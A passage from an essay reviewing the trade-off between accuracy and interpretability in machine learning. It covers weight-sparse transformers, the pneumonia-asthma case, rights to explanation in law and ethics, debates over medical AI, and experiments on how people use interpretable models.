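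| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 times | 1.22 times | about 8 times |

Mack and colleagues put the overhead at 8 to 14 times at the 1.3-billion scale, but in their measurements the higher figure is for the smaller model. The overhead seems to fall as models grow, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Some of the saving comes from engineering alone. The larger model took 1.22 times as long per token as the dense model, but a version that stored its list took 3.15 times as long. The extra training text is needed only once, whereas a weight-sparse model needs extra computation every time someone uses it.

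The dense model's training was stopped after 3 billion tokens to match the performance of the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer, which was trained on 20 billion. Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck imposes no obvious ceiling on what a model can do. The experiment shows that a ParityTransformer can match a lightly trained dense model, but not whether it could match a fully trained one, since early improvements usually take the least training.

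The figure of 8 also can't be compared directly with 100 to 1,000, because the ParityTransformer is less restricted. Its attention heads are ordinary. Mack and colleagues also tried putting a bottleneck before attention, but found the result harder to interpret. The weights inside the MLPs are unrestricted too, so a reader can see which features enter an MLP but can't easily tell what it does with them.

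The built-in features gave better control than features from sparse autoencoders fitted to dense models. Changing a few built-in features was more likely to switch the model's answer, for example from one pronoun to another. But they did worse on a test of whether a short written description fits each feature, so a feature can matter to the model's calculation without being easy to put into words.

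### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits, and with it some of Drori's objections. They asked of a single non-zero weight whether anybody can say in one line when it matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change.
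2. Have a language model write up to 100 short rules that describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Keep the weight at zero everywhere except where a rule applies. A good rule restores at least 75% of what the model lost. Applying the weight only where the rule does not hold must restore no more than 25%.
4. Reject any rule that covers more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would pass trivially.
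5. Test the best rule again on text that played no part in writing it.

They applied this to Gao and colleagues' model of Python code, to a sparse and a dense model by Drori with the same design, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The stricter test requires a weight to pass reliably over ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed reliably on ten |
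|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. Sparse training raised the reliable share about sixfold on Drori's pair. Among the weights with the largest effects on a sparse model's predictions, about a quarter passed.

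Even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable one-line description. Some may have a role that depends on a condition such as "inside an unclosed quotation", which the rules can't express because they cover only nearby tokens. The percentages also varied by as much as 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the weights set to zero are trivially interpretable, which brings the interpretable share to the great majority of all weights, but that share mainly reflects how many weights the training removed.

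### Separable parts and small models

The meaning of "interpretable" has changed. Rudin's simple models fit on a sheet of paper, but a weight-sparse transformer can have millions of non-zero weights, and enlarging it while keeping that number fixed counts as an improvement. People can follow only one part of it at a time, which is closer to Lipton's decomposability than to his simulatability. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

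Measures of separability can conflict. Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed total size, circuits from models with more non-zero weights tended to work better when every unit was limited to two values, on or off. Units limited in this way would be easier to describe. A designer would therefore have to choose between aiming for fewer connections and aiming for simpler units before measuring how much either one reduces accuracy.

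These results all come from models far smaller than the leading ones. Gao and colleagues say that it remains difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. The larger ParityTransformer is about the size of GPT-2, from 2019. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that measure GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, took about 2,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the ParityTransformer's size and training length, and today's leading models take far more. If one of them cost 100 million dollars to train, an interpretable version would cost 800 million at an eightfold multiple and 10 billion at a hundredfold one, assuming that the multiples stayed the same at that scale, which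 nobody has tested. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model by their method. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no amount of computation would make them interpretable.

Researchers have suggested using sparse models as stand-ins for dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. They then changed the unit in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. This approach preserves the dense model's accuracy,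 but it makes the sparse model a post-hoc explanation whose fidelity has to be checked.

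## The aims that interpretability serves

A scorecard's extra mistakes and a sparse language model's extra computation are worth accepting only if somebody benefits from the interpretability. Fazelpour describes interpretability as a means to other goals, such as safer use, fair procedures and public accountability. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise holds that opacity is a problem when it interferes with a particular purpose. On this view, a lender can't decide how much accuracy to give up without knowing who needs to understand what. Some purposes require understanding the whole model, while others require understanding only a single decision. Sometimes a post-hoc explanation is enough, and sometimes a better test or an appeals process would serve the purpose without any explanation of the model.

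### Errors that a test score misses

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

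The warning came from another method in the project, which learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% die without it, compared with 11% of other patients (the figures are invented). A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics is right about both past patients and test patients, because both groups received intensive care. But a hospital that used this prediction to send asthmatics home would raise their risk to 25%.

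The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma input. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network might have recommended sending them home too. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which the researchers could change to zero or a positive number.

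Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with ten pair terms to the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model also gave a lower risk to asthmatics, as well as to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors may have treated these last two groups earlier and more aggressively too. The researchers on the 1990s project had readable models but did not notice the last two patterns, so even with a readable model, somebody still has to recognise that a pattern is dangerous.

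Using an interpretable model barely reduced accuracy on this task or on a second one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted ensemble | 0.849 | 0.784 |

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk on the same work, adds that the GAM was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. The researchers had accepted a loss of accuracy because the readable models they had then were weaker.

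To find errors of this kind, people need to understand the whole model, since they don't know in advance which patients it endangers. The researchers could have found the asthma pattern in a neural network with a post-hoc method, by switching asthma on and off in each record and watching the predicted risk. They could feasibly repeat this check for all 46 inputs. But a network may also combine inputs, and there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. A doctor can plot all 56 terms of the GAM with pair terms and go through them one by one, and nothing else in the model affects its predictions.

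An analyst who finds a dangerous pattern still has to decide how to repair it. If the analyst deletes the asthma column and retrains the model, related inputs such as wheezing may take over part of its effect. Setting the asthma term to zero treats an asthmatic like an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which probably still understates the danger of sending her home. Doctors have to supply the right value, because the records contain too few untreated asthmatics to estimate it. The repaired model will also probably do slightly worse on the test patients, even though it is better for deciding whom to admit.

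Reading a model can also expose mistakes in the data, as it did when power engineers commented on the regression models that Rudin's team built to predict manhole fires. A post-hoc summary of a boosted ensemble might have prompted some of the same comments, but when something looked wrong, the team would have had to work out whether the fault was in the data, the ensemble or the summary.

Caruana and colleagues found a similar problem when they plotted the effect of heart rate. In the data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, the code for a rate that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A histogram of the heart rates would have shown the same gap without any model, so some errors can be found by simpler means than restricting the model.

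### Reasons owed to the people affected

People subject to a model's decisions, such as refused borrowers, have different needs from engineers. In 2009, Washington, D.C. began scoring teachers with a complicated, proprietary model and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh uses this case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions, whether an algorithm or an ordinary bureaucracy makes the decisions.

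She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh calls the interest in this case informed self-advocacy. People with this ability can influence the rules by telling decision-makers what matters to them, plan around the rules (for example, by paying off debt before applying for a loan), and challenge decisions that are unfair or based on a mistake. She argues that these abilities matter most when an institution has power over people and they can't realistically avoid it. If people lack these abilities, the institution's decisions are neither legitimate nor fair. Credit is probably such an institution in societies where people need it to carry out their plans.

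Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers should have a duty to explain, since people would otherwise depend on the decision-makers' goodwill. She asks for causal explanations, which describe how the rules produce decisions, and normative explanations, which give the reasons in favour of those rules. Under her proposal, some of the causal explanations cover effects across the whole population, and experts provide these for free.

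An interpretable model such as a scorecard can show a borrower that a short job history lowers her score by three points, so she can plan around the rule and check whether the lender has her employment dates right. Neither the scorecard nor any method for explaining models can show her why job history should count, because the justification isn't in the model. A post-hoc explanation may help her with a single refusal. For example, if the lender used the wrong figure for her debt, a counterfactual explanation that mentions debt could lead her to the mistake. But it arrives after the refusal and describes only one way to get a different answer, so it is less useful for planning than the scorecard.

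A loss of accuracy is relevant to the third condition. Suppose a scorecard misjudges 16% of borrowers and an ensemble misjudges 15%. Among 10,000 applicants, the scorecard makes 100 more mistakes, some of which involve refusing people who would have repaid. Their complaint may be as serious as that of a borrower who gets no explanation. Vredenburgh concludes that the drawbacks of requiring explanations are tolerable, but whether that holds for a particular lender must depend partly on the size of the accuracy gap.

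Cordasco and Véliz challenged her argument in 2026. They say that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it independently. In some decisions, the criteria can't be fixed in advance and have to be discovered along the way. For example, a panel appointing a research director might recognise the merit of an unusual career that its initial criteria didn't cover. If the panel had to justify its choice by criteria that an outsider could check, it would sometimes pass over the best candidate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to full explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may justify them in particular cases. Their objection has less force against a lender, who chooses in advance what to predict and which inputs to use. *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that no such right exists for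 most kinds of explanation in most cases.

Babic and colleagues made a different argument in 2021, about procedural fairness in health care. Fazelpour reports that they distinguish diagnosis, where accuracy may come first, from allocating resources, where they would accept a less accurate interpretable model as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". According to Grote, they hold that a fair procedure for deciding who gets treated first must rely on medically meaningful variables.

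A patient who loses out to another needs to know that the same acceptable criteria applied to both, which requires knowledge of the whole model. An audit of outcomes could show that two groups of patients received treatment at equal rates, but not that the ranking relied on medical need. Babic and colleagues distrust post-hoc explanations in medicine and would rather have doctors look at whether a model is safe and effective. So when they ask for interpretability, they are asking for a restricted model, which can be less accurate.

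### What the law requires

Legal rights to an explanation are narrower than the moral right that Vredenburgh defends. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her specific reasons, and saying that her score was too low isn't enough. Lenders usually list up to four reasons. A lender using a scorecard can take them from the items on which the applicant lost the most points, but a lender using an ensemble needs a post-hoc method, and the list is only as accurate as that method is faithful to the model.

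The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in its recitals, which are not binding. The rules may not apply to a lender if a loan officer makes the final decision.

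Article 86 of the EU's AI Act explicitly gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. After a postponement, the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

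None of these laws requires a particular type of model. A lender can keep using an ensemble if its explanations satisfy the courts, but nobody yet knows how accurately European courts will expect those explanations to reflect how the model works.

### Scientific understanding

A scientist who fits a model to patient records may want to learn about a disease rather than about the model. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in 2020, which correspond to the kinds of opacity that Grote lists:

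- Functional transparency is knowledge of how the model works as a whole.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries this out.
- Run transparency is knowledge of how the model produced a particular result.

A model can have one kind of transparency without the others. If a company publishes a neural network's code and weights, outsiders can see how the software works but may still not know how the network as a whole gets from symptoms to a diagnosis. A borrower who was refused a loan and wants to correct a mistake mainly needs run transparency. A scientist looking for general patterns needs functional transparency, though even a complete understanding of the model would not be enough to understand the disease.

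In the pneumonia GAM, predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which can change a patient's activity and health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Either jump could also be an accident of the data. Caruana warned in a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. Another curve shows lower risk for patients with no recorded result for a certain blood test, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A scientist who interpreted these curves as biological effects would probably be wrong about both age and the blood test.

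The curves are still useful as a source of hypotheses. Post-hoc explanations can also suggest hypotheses, because the scientist will test each one separately before relying on it. An explanation that misdescribes the model therefore wastes an experiment but doesn't harm a patient.

Scientists also seldom have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. A hospital has to use one model to decide whom to admit, but a scientist can fit both a neural network and a GAM to the same records and learn from each. Grote, for example, suggests first using a complex model to discover patterns, then discarding those that fail further tests and building a simpler model from the rest.

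### The case for tested results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not demand interpretable models when they are less accurate. He begins with why people expect explanations from experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know the relevant causes almost completely, and her explanation lets other people judge the design and gives them a reason to trust it. If medicine were like engineering, it would be reasonable to distrust a system that couldn't explain its advice.

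London replies that medicine is not like engineering. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to prescribe both, because experience showed that patients benefited.

Theories about why a treatment should work have a much worse record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London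 concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation.

He adds that doctors' judgement is often opaque. When a doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient who is older or sicker than the people in the trials, she may be unable to say exactly what she relied on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. It is at least easy to measure how often a model is right.

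A less accurate model leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London therefore argues that a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show that patients gain enough in return. He doubts that they do, because an interpretable model describes associations rather than causes, and people who can read it may be tempted to use it for decisions it can't support.

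London sees the asthma case as an example of this. The model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, which is useful for finding patients who need more care than they currently get. It couldn't predict who would die without treatment, because the data didn't contain that information. Caruana agrees that the unrepaired model is right for an insurer and wrong for decisions about treatment. London proposes approving each model only for specific tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. He also wants developers to test each model on several data sets, compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it once it is in use.

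London's argument applies only if there is a gap in accuracy, so it gives no reason to prefer a random forest to the pneumonia GAM, which was slightly more accurate. His remedy would have kept the asthma model from deciding admissions until somebody had tested it for that purpose. But the test would have been a trial in which some asthmatics were sent home, a danger the researchers avoided by reading the rule. Someone might also have foreseen the danger from how the data arose, since anyone who knew that every patient in the records had received treatment could have asked which groups received more of it.

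Maya Krishnan argued more generally in 2020 that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In her view, people who call opacity the problem mistake one possible solution, interpretability, for the problem itself and overlook other solutions. She recommends stating the aim and pursuing it directly.

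Testing a model works well for some aims. A lender who worries about discrimination can compare how often his model wrongly refuses good borrowers in two groups. A doctor can justify relying on a blood test by its record, even if she doesn't know the chemistry. But somebody has to know what to test for. The pneumonia researchers would have had to think of asthmatics, chest-pain patients and perhaps pregnant women before they could check the networks' predictions for these groups.

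Krishnan's advice is also harder to follow when understanding is part of the aim. A borrower can't plan around a rule she doesn't know, however accurate the model is. But she doesn't need the model's details if the lender publishes a rule reliable enough to plan by, such as a promise to accept anyone with no late payments and debts below a fifth of income. An appeals office with access to her file could correct mistakes in her record. Vredenburgh's second condition requires explanations to protect people better than alternatives like these do.

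### Grote on new hospitals and clinical judgement

Grote agrees with London that tests should measure patients' health and not only a model's predictions. He has two objections to relying on such tests alone.

Trial results for a model are less likely to hold at other hospitals than trial results for a drug. If a drug trial includes all the relevant kinds of patient, doctors can often expect roughly the same benefit elsewhere. A model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff use different cameras or label their data differently. One model for detecting eye disease in diabetics did better than specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Other models detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of them relied on text printed on the image or on the position of the patient's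 shoulders. Grote argues that developers need to know which variables a model uses so that they can catch such problems before it is widely adopted.

This shows that one successful trial is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the model must be interpretable. A hospital could test a black box on its own patients before using it, and London's proposal already includes testing on several data sets. Grote himself says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. He also grants that saliency maps can reveal glaring cases, such as reliance on printed text. An interpretable model is most valuable where local tests are weak, for instance because a hospital sees few patients with the disease each year.

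Grote's second objection is that a doctor who doesn't know what a model relied on can't tell when to overrule it, especially when the disease is rare. A model that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about her patient. London's approach leaves her little to do except defer to the model, which also makes it harder to discuss the choice of treatment with the patient. Junior doctors who always defer may never become experts.

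Here the doctor needs to understand one prediction at a time. The readmission GAM has over 4,000 terms, but a doctor can see a list of the ones that raise a single patient's risk most. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, frequent recent hospital stays dominated the top of the list. The listed contributions are exact because the model itself adds them up. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an approximate explanation of a black box can also improve decisions and help doctors justify them. Experiments with users are needed to determine whether either kind of explanation helps. Grote knew of no study that had tested post-hoc explanations with medical professionals in realistic clinical settings.

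Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, add a practical reply to the charge of lethal prejudice. Doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and the black box saves no lives if they refuse to use it. Blackman reviewed both sides of the medical debate and found a compelling case against letting black boxes act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

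For reading medical images, Grote favours neural networks with medical knowledge built in, such as the prototype model for mammograms, and doesn't think decision trees can replace neural networks. The mammogram model's AUC for estimating whether a lesion was malignant was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote acknowledges that nobody had shown that such models lead doctors to make fewer mistakes. If interpretable models turn out to be less accurate, he would still prefer one that works predictably across hospitals to one that does very well in some and fails badly in others, a preference he describes as a value judgement.

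### Diagnosis and the allocation of a scarce resource

How much accuracy a hospital should give up for interpretability depends on why it wants interpretability. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. A black-box model misses 10 of the cancers, an interpretable model misses 15, and both raise the same number of false alarms. A doctor also looks at every scan.

If the doctor catches 2 of the black box's 10 misses, 8 patients go undiagnosed. The interpretable model misses 15, so it is acceptable only if she catches at least 7 of them, five more than with the black box. If she catches fewer, more patients die so that she can follow the model's reasoning, and London's charge is fair. The patients' interests don't conflict in a way that would change this, because an accurate diagnosis for one takes nothing from another.

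Suppose the same hospital has 100 places in a home-nursing programme for 1,000 patients who are about to leave. The programme prevents 40 readmissions if the hospital selects patients with a black-box model, and 38 if it uses a published points score. Either way, 900 patients miss out because the places went to other patients.

With the points score, these patients can check their own records and object to the criteria. For example, they might object that the score counts earlier hospital visits, which puts people who live far from a hospital at a disadvantage. A test can show how many readmissions each method prevents, but not whether such people should have a lower priority. By Babic and colleagues' argument, the hospital could accept two more readmissions in exchange for a procedure that patients can examine, even if no objection ever changes the result. In the diagnosis case, the hospital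 had no reason to accept any loss that the doctor couldn't make up.

But if the points score prevented only 20 readmissions, the programme would lose half of its benefit, and the patients who went back to hospital as a result could reasonably reject the score. The hospital might also get some of the fairness while keeping the black box, if it published its priorities, used the model only to estimate how much each patient would benefit, and paid an independent body to audit the estimates. Patients could then debate the priorities, though they would have to trust the auditors about the estimates.

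The stakes matter as much as the type of decision. If the scarce resource were ventilators instead of nursing visits, two fewer successes could mean two deaths, and the hospital would need a much stronger reason to accept them. When beds are short, pneumonia admissions involve both types of decision, because the hospital has to predict who is in danger and decide who gets a bed.

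## What happens when people use the models

In the cancer-screening example, the less accurate model was acceptable only if the doctor caught enough of its extra mistakes. The same condition applies wherever a person makes decisions using a model's predictions. A loan officer can overrule correct predictions as well as wrong ones, so her decisions may be more or less accurate than the predictions, which are all that benchmarks such as TabArena measure.

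Suppose a loan officer handles 1,000 applications with the help of a black box that misjudges 100 of them. She can't see how it reaches its answers. She corrects 10 of its mistakes but also overrules it in 20 cases where it was right. With an interpretable model that misjudges 130, she can see what the model took into account, so she corrects 50 mistakes and spoils 15 right answers. (The figures are invented.)

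| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 100 | 130 |
| Errors she corrects | 10 | 50 |
| Right answers she spoils | 20 | 15 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 110 | 95 |

The less accurate model leads to more accurate decisions here only because the officer corrects so many more of its mistakes. If she corrected 35 instead of 50, she would end up with 110 errors with either model. The lender could also let the black box decide alone, which would leave 100 errors, fewer than when the officer uses it. For the officer and the interpretable model to make fewer than 100 errors, she has to correct at least 46 of the model's 130 mistakes.

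The case for an interpretable model depends on whether being able to follow how it works leads people to overrule it more often when it is wrong, or less often when it is right.

### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, publishing their hypotheses before each one (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model.

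The first experiment randomly split 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw the same predicted apartment prices, but the model they were shown used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments whose true prices were revealed, then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

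People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-input model, whose weights were hidden. In every group with a model, including those that could see the weights, the average participant's estimates were less accurate than the model's own.

The last two apartments were meant to mislead people who relied on the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. On the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights made larger errors than those who didn't, and people with no model made smaller errors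 than either group.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model and revised their estimates afterwards. The visible weights made no significant difference to how well people corrected the two bad predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. Participants who got the message corrected the model more on average, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant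 difference.

The guessing step might also have contributed to the effect in the first two experiments. Someone who can work out that the model will predict $1.5 million has that figure in mind when she makes her own estimate, while someone who can't see the weights may assume that the model allows for the strange layout, and guess lower. But the effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so this can't be the whole explanation.

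A warning that an applicant is unusual matters for the trade-off because it also works with a black-box model. The program that produces the warning needs only applicants' records, so a lender could add it to an ensemble without losing any accuracy.

These experiments isolate the effect of showing a model's workings, since the predictions stayed the same. They don't test what happens when the interpretable model and its rival make different predictions. The visible weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who used the large weight on bathrooms to work out where the model would fail and designed the traps accordingly. The researchers who rejected the pneumonia networks had likewise found the danger by reading a rule before anyone used it on a patient. Spotting such a flaw seems much harder while pricing one apartment after another.

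### Models that confuse their users

In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight weights did worst on ordinary apartments. Compared with people who saw no weights, they were worse at guessing the model's predictions, strayed further from those predictions, and made less accurate estimates of their own. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. Still, a model with eight weights is very short compared with most GAMs.

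*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found something similar among people who worked in the relevant fields. The study surveyed 168 people from primary and secondary education about models that predict which pupils will fail, and 168 from real estate about models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP values. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear model with its formula. Participants had to predict each model's output for one pupil or house, then name its most important input overall.

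On average, people did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes on either task, and they rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. The tree diagram was the least helpful for finding the most important input. Many people picked whatever was at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, even though they had already read which inputs mattered most.

This is limited evidence about whether people understood the models. Each person answered one question of each kind per model, and some misread the second question as asking about the particular pupil or house. People can also answer the first question using common sense. A teacher may correctly guess that a model will flag a pupil with many past failures without knowing anything about the model. Bell and colleagues would partly accept this, since they argue that people can know what a system does without knowing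 how it works, as most people do with a television. But a teacher who predicts the model's output from her own judgement cannot tell when the model is wrong.

Bell and colleagues also compared accuracy. In both fields, the best black box and the best interpretable model were within about one percentage point of each other. The gap was wider on a measure closer to how an assessor would use the housing model. If assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, they need the model to rank the right ones highest. Of the quarter ranked highest, 85% belonged there for boosted trees, the best black box, and 78% for the best interpretable model, so using the interpretable model would waste 70 more inspections in every 1,000.

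They conclude that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the most explainable. The survey doesn't quite support this, because it used the random forest rather than the boosted trees. On the same measure, the forest scored 70% for pupils, equal to the linear model, and 78% for houses, equal to the tree.

### Data scientists and planted errors

Data scientists should be better able than teachers or estate agents to benefit from a readable model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had a GAM built from boosted trees, with a plot of each curve, and the other five had a boosted ensemble explained by SHAP. The two models were almost equally accurate.

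The researchers altered the data to recreate problems that data scientists commonly face, then asked questions related to each one. They gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The age of some high earners replaced by 38, the average | 4 |
| Three different names for the same kind of federal job | 1 |
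| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 |

Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average. Most noticed the last two, though the question about the 1994 data nearly revealed the answer. The first four were hidden in the data, and participants caught them in only 11 of 44 chances. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

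That spike is the kind of problem the pneumonia GAM revealed, and Caruana worked on both that model and this study. Even when a curve shows an error plainly, a reader has to ask why it is there. The pneumonia researchers knew about hospitals and were looking for problems, whereas these participants had an unfamiliar data set and a list of questions.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Half saw the real explanations, and half saw nonsense explanations that showed the least important inputs as the most important. Participants who saw the nonsense were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the GAM, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. More experienced participants were less inclined to accept the nonsense.

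The survey does give interpretable models some support. People with the GAM answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than people with SHAP, and found the work less demanding. But neither study had a group without a tool, so neither shows whether the plots helped people find errors they would otherwise have missed.

### Trust and reliance

A user may also ignore an interpretable model because it looks too simple. Fazelpour cites a 2019 finding by Lu and colleagues that people lost trust in an algorithm's predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. If the loan officer reacted this way, she would overrule more of the tree's right answers, and the lender would lose accuracy from her decisions as well as from using the simpler model.

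There was no such loss in the apartment experiments, where people followed the two-input model as closely as the hidden one. In the first two experiments, participants had already watched the model price ten apartments and seen the true prices, which may have reassured them. But the result was the same in the third experiment, where participants had no practice with the model.

Explanations can also have the opposite effect and make people trust a model too much. Fazelpour cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations highlighted the parts of an input behind a prediction. These explanations made users rely more on the model and check it less carefully, and their decisions were worse as a result.

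Whether relying more on a model is harmful depends on how well people overrule it. The loan officer with the black box corrected 10 errors and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. If an explanation made her overrule the model half as often, she would correct 5 errors and introduce 10, and the total would fall from 110 errors to 105. Suppose a more skilled colleague corrects 40 errors and introduces only 10, for a total of 70. If the same explanation halved his interventions, his total would rise to 85. In both cases, the explanation changes the number of errors without improving anyone's understanding of the model.

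Users' opinions are a poor guide to which of these is happening. Bell and colleagues cite one study in which explanations raised people's confidence but had a negligible effect on the quality of their final decisions. In another, users of a system in an employment setting preferred explanations that made no sense to them over having none.

### Knowing when a model is wrong

To correct a model, a person has to know where it fails, which is different from knowing what it will predict. People who saw the two-input apartment model could predict its output very well but still accepted its worst mistakes. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites evidence from Bansal and colleagues (2019) that a person and a model do better together when the person's mental model, or idea of how the system behaves, is accurate.

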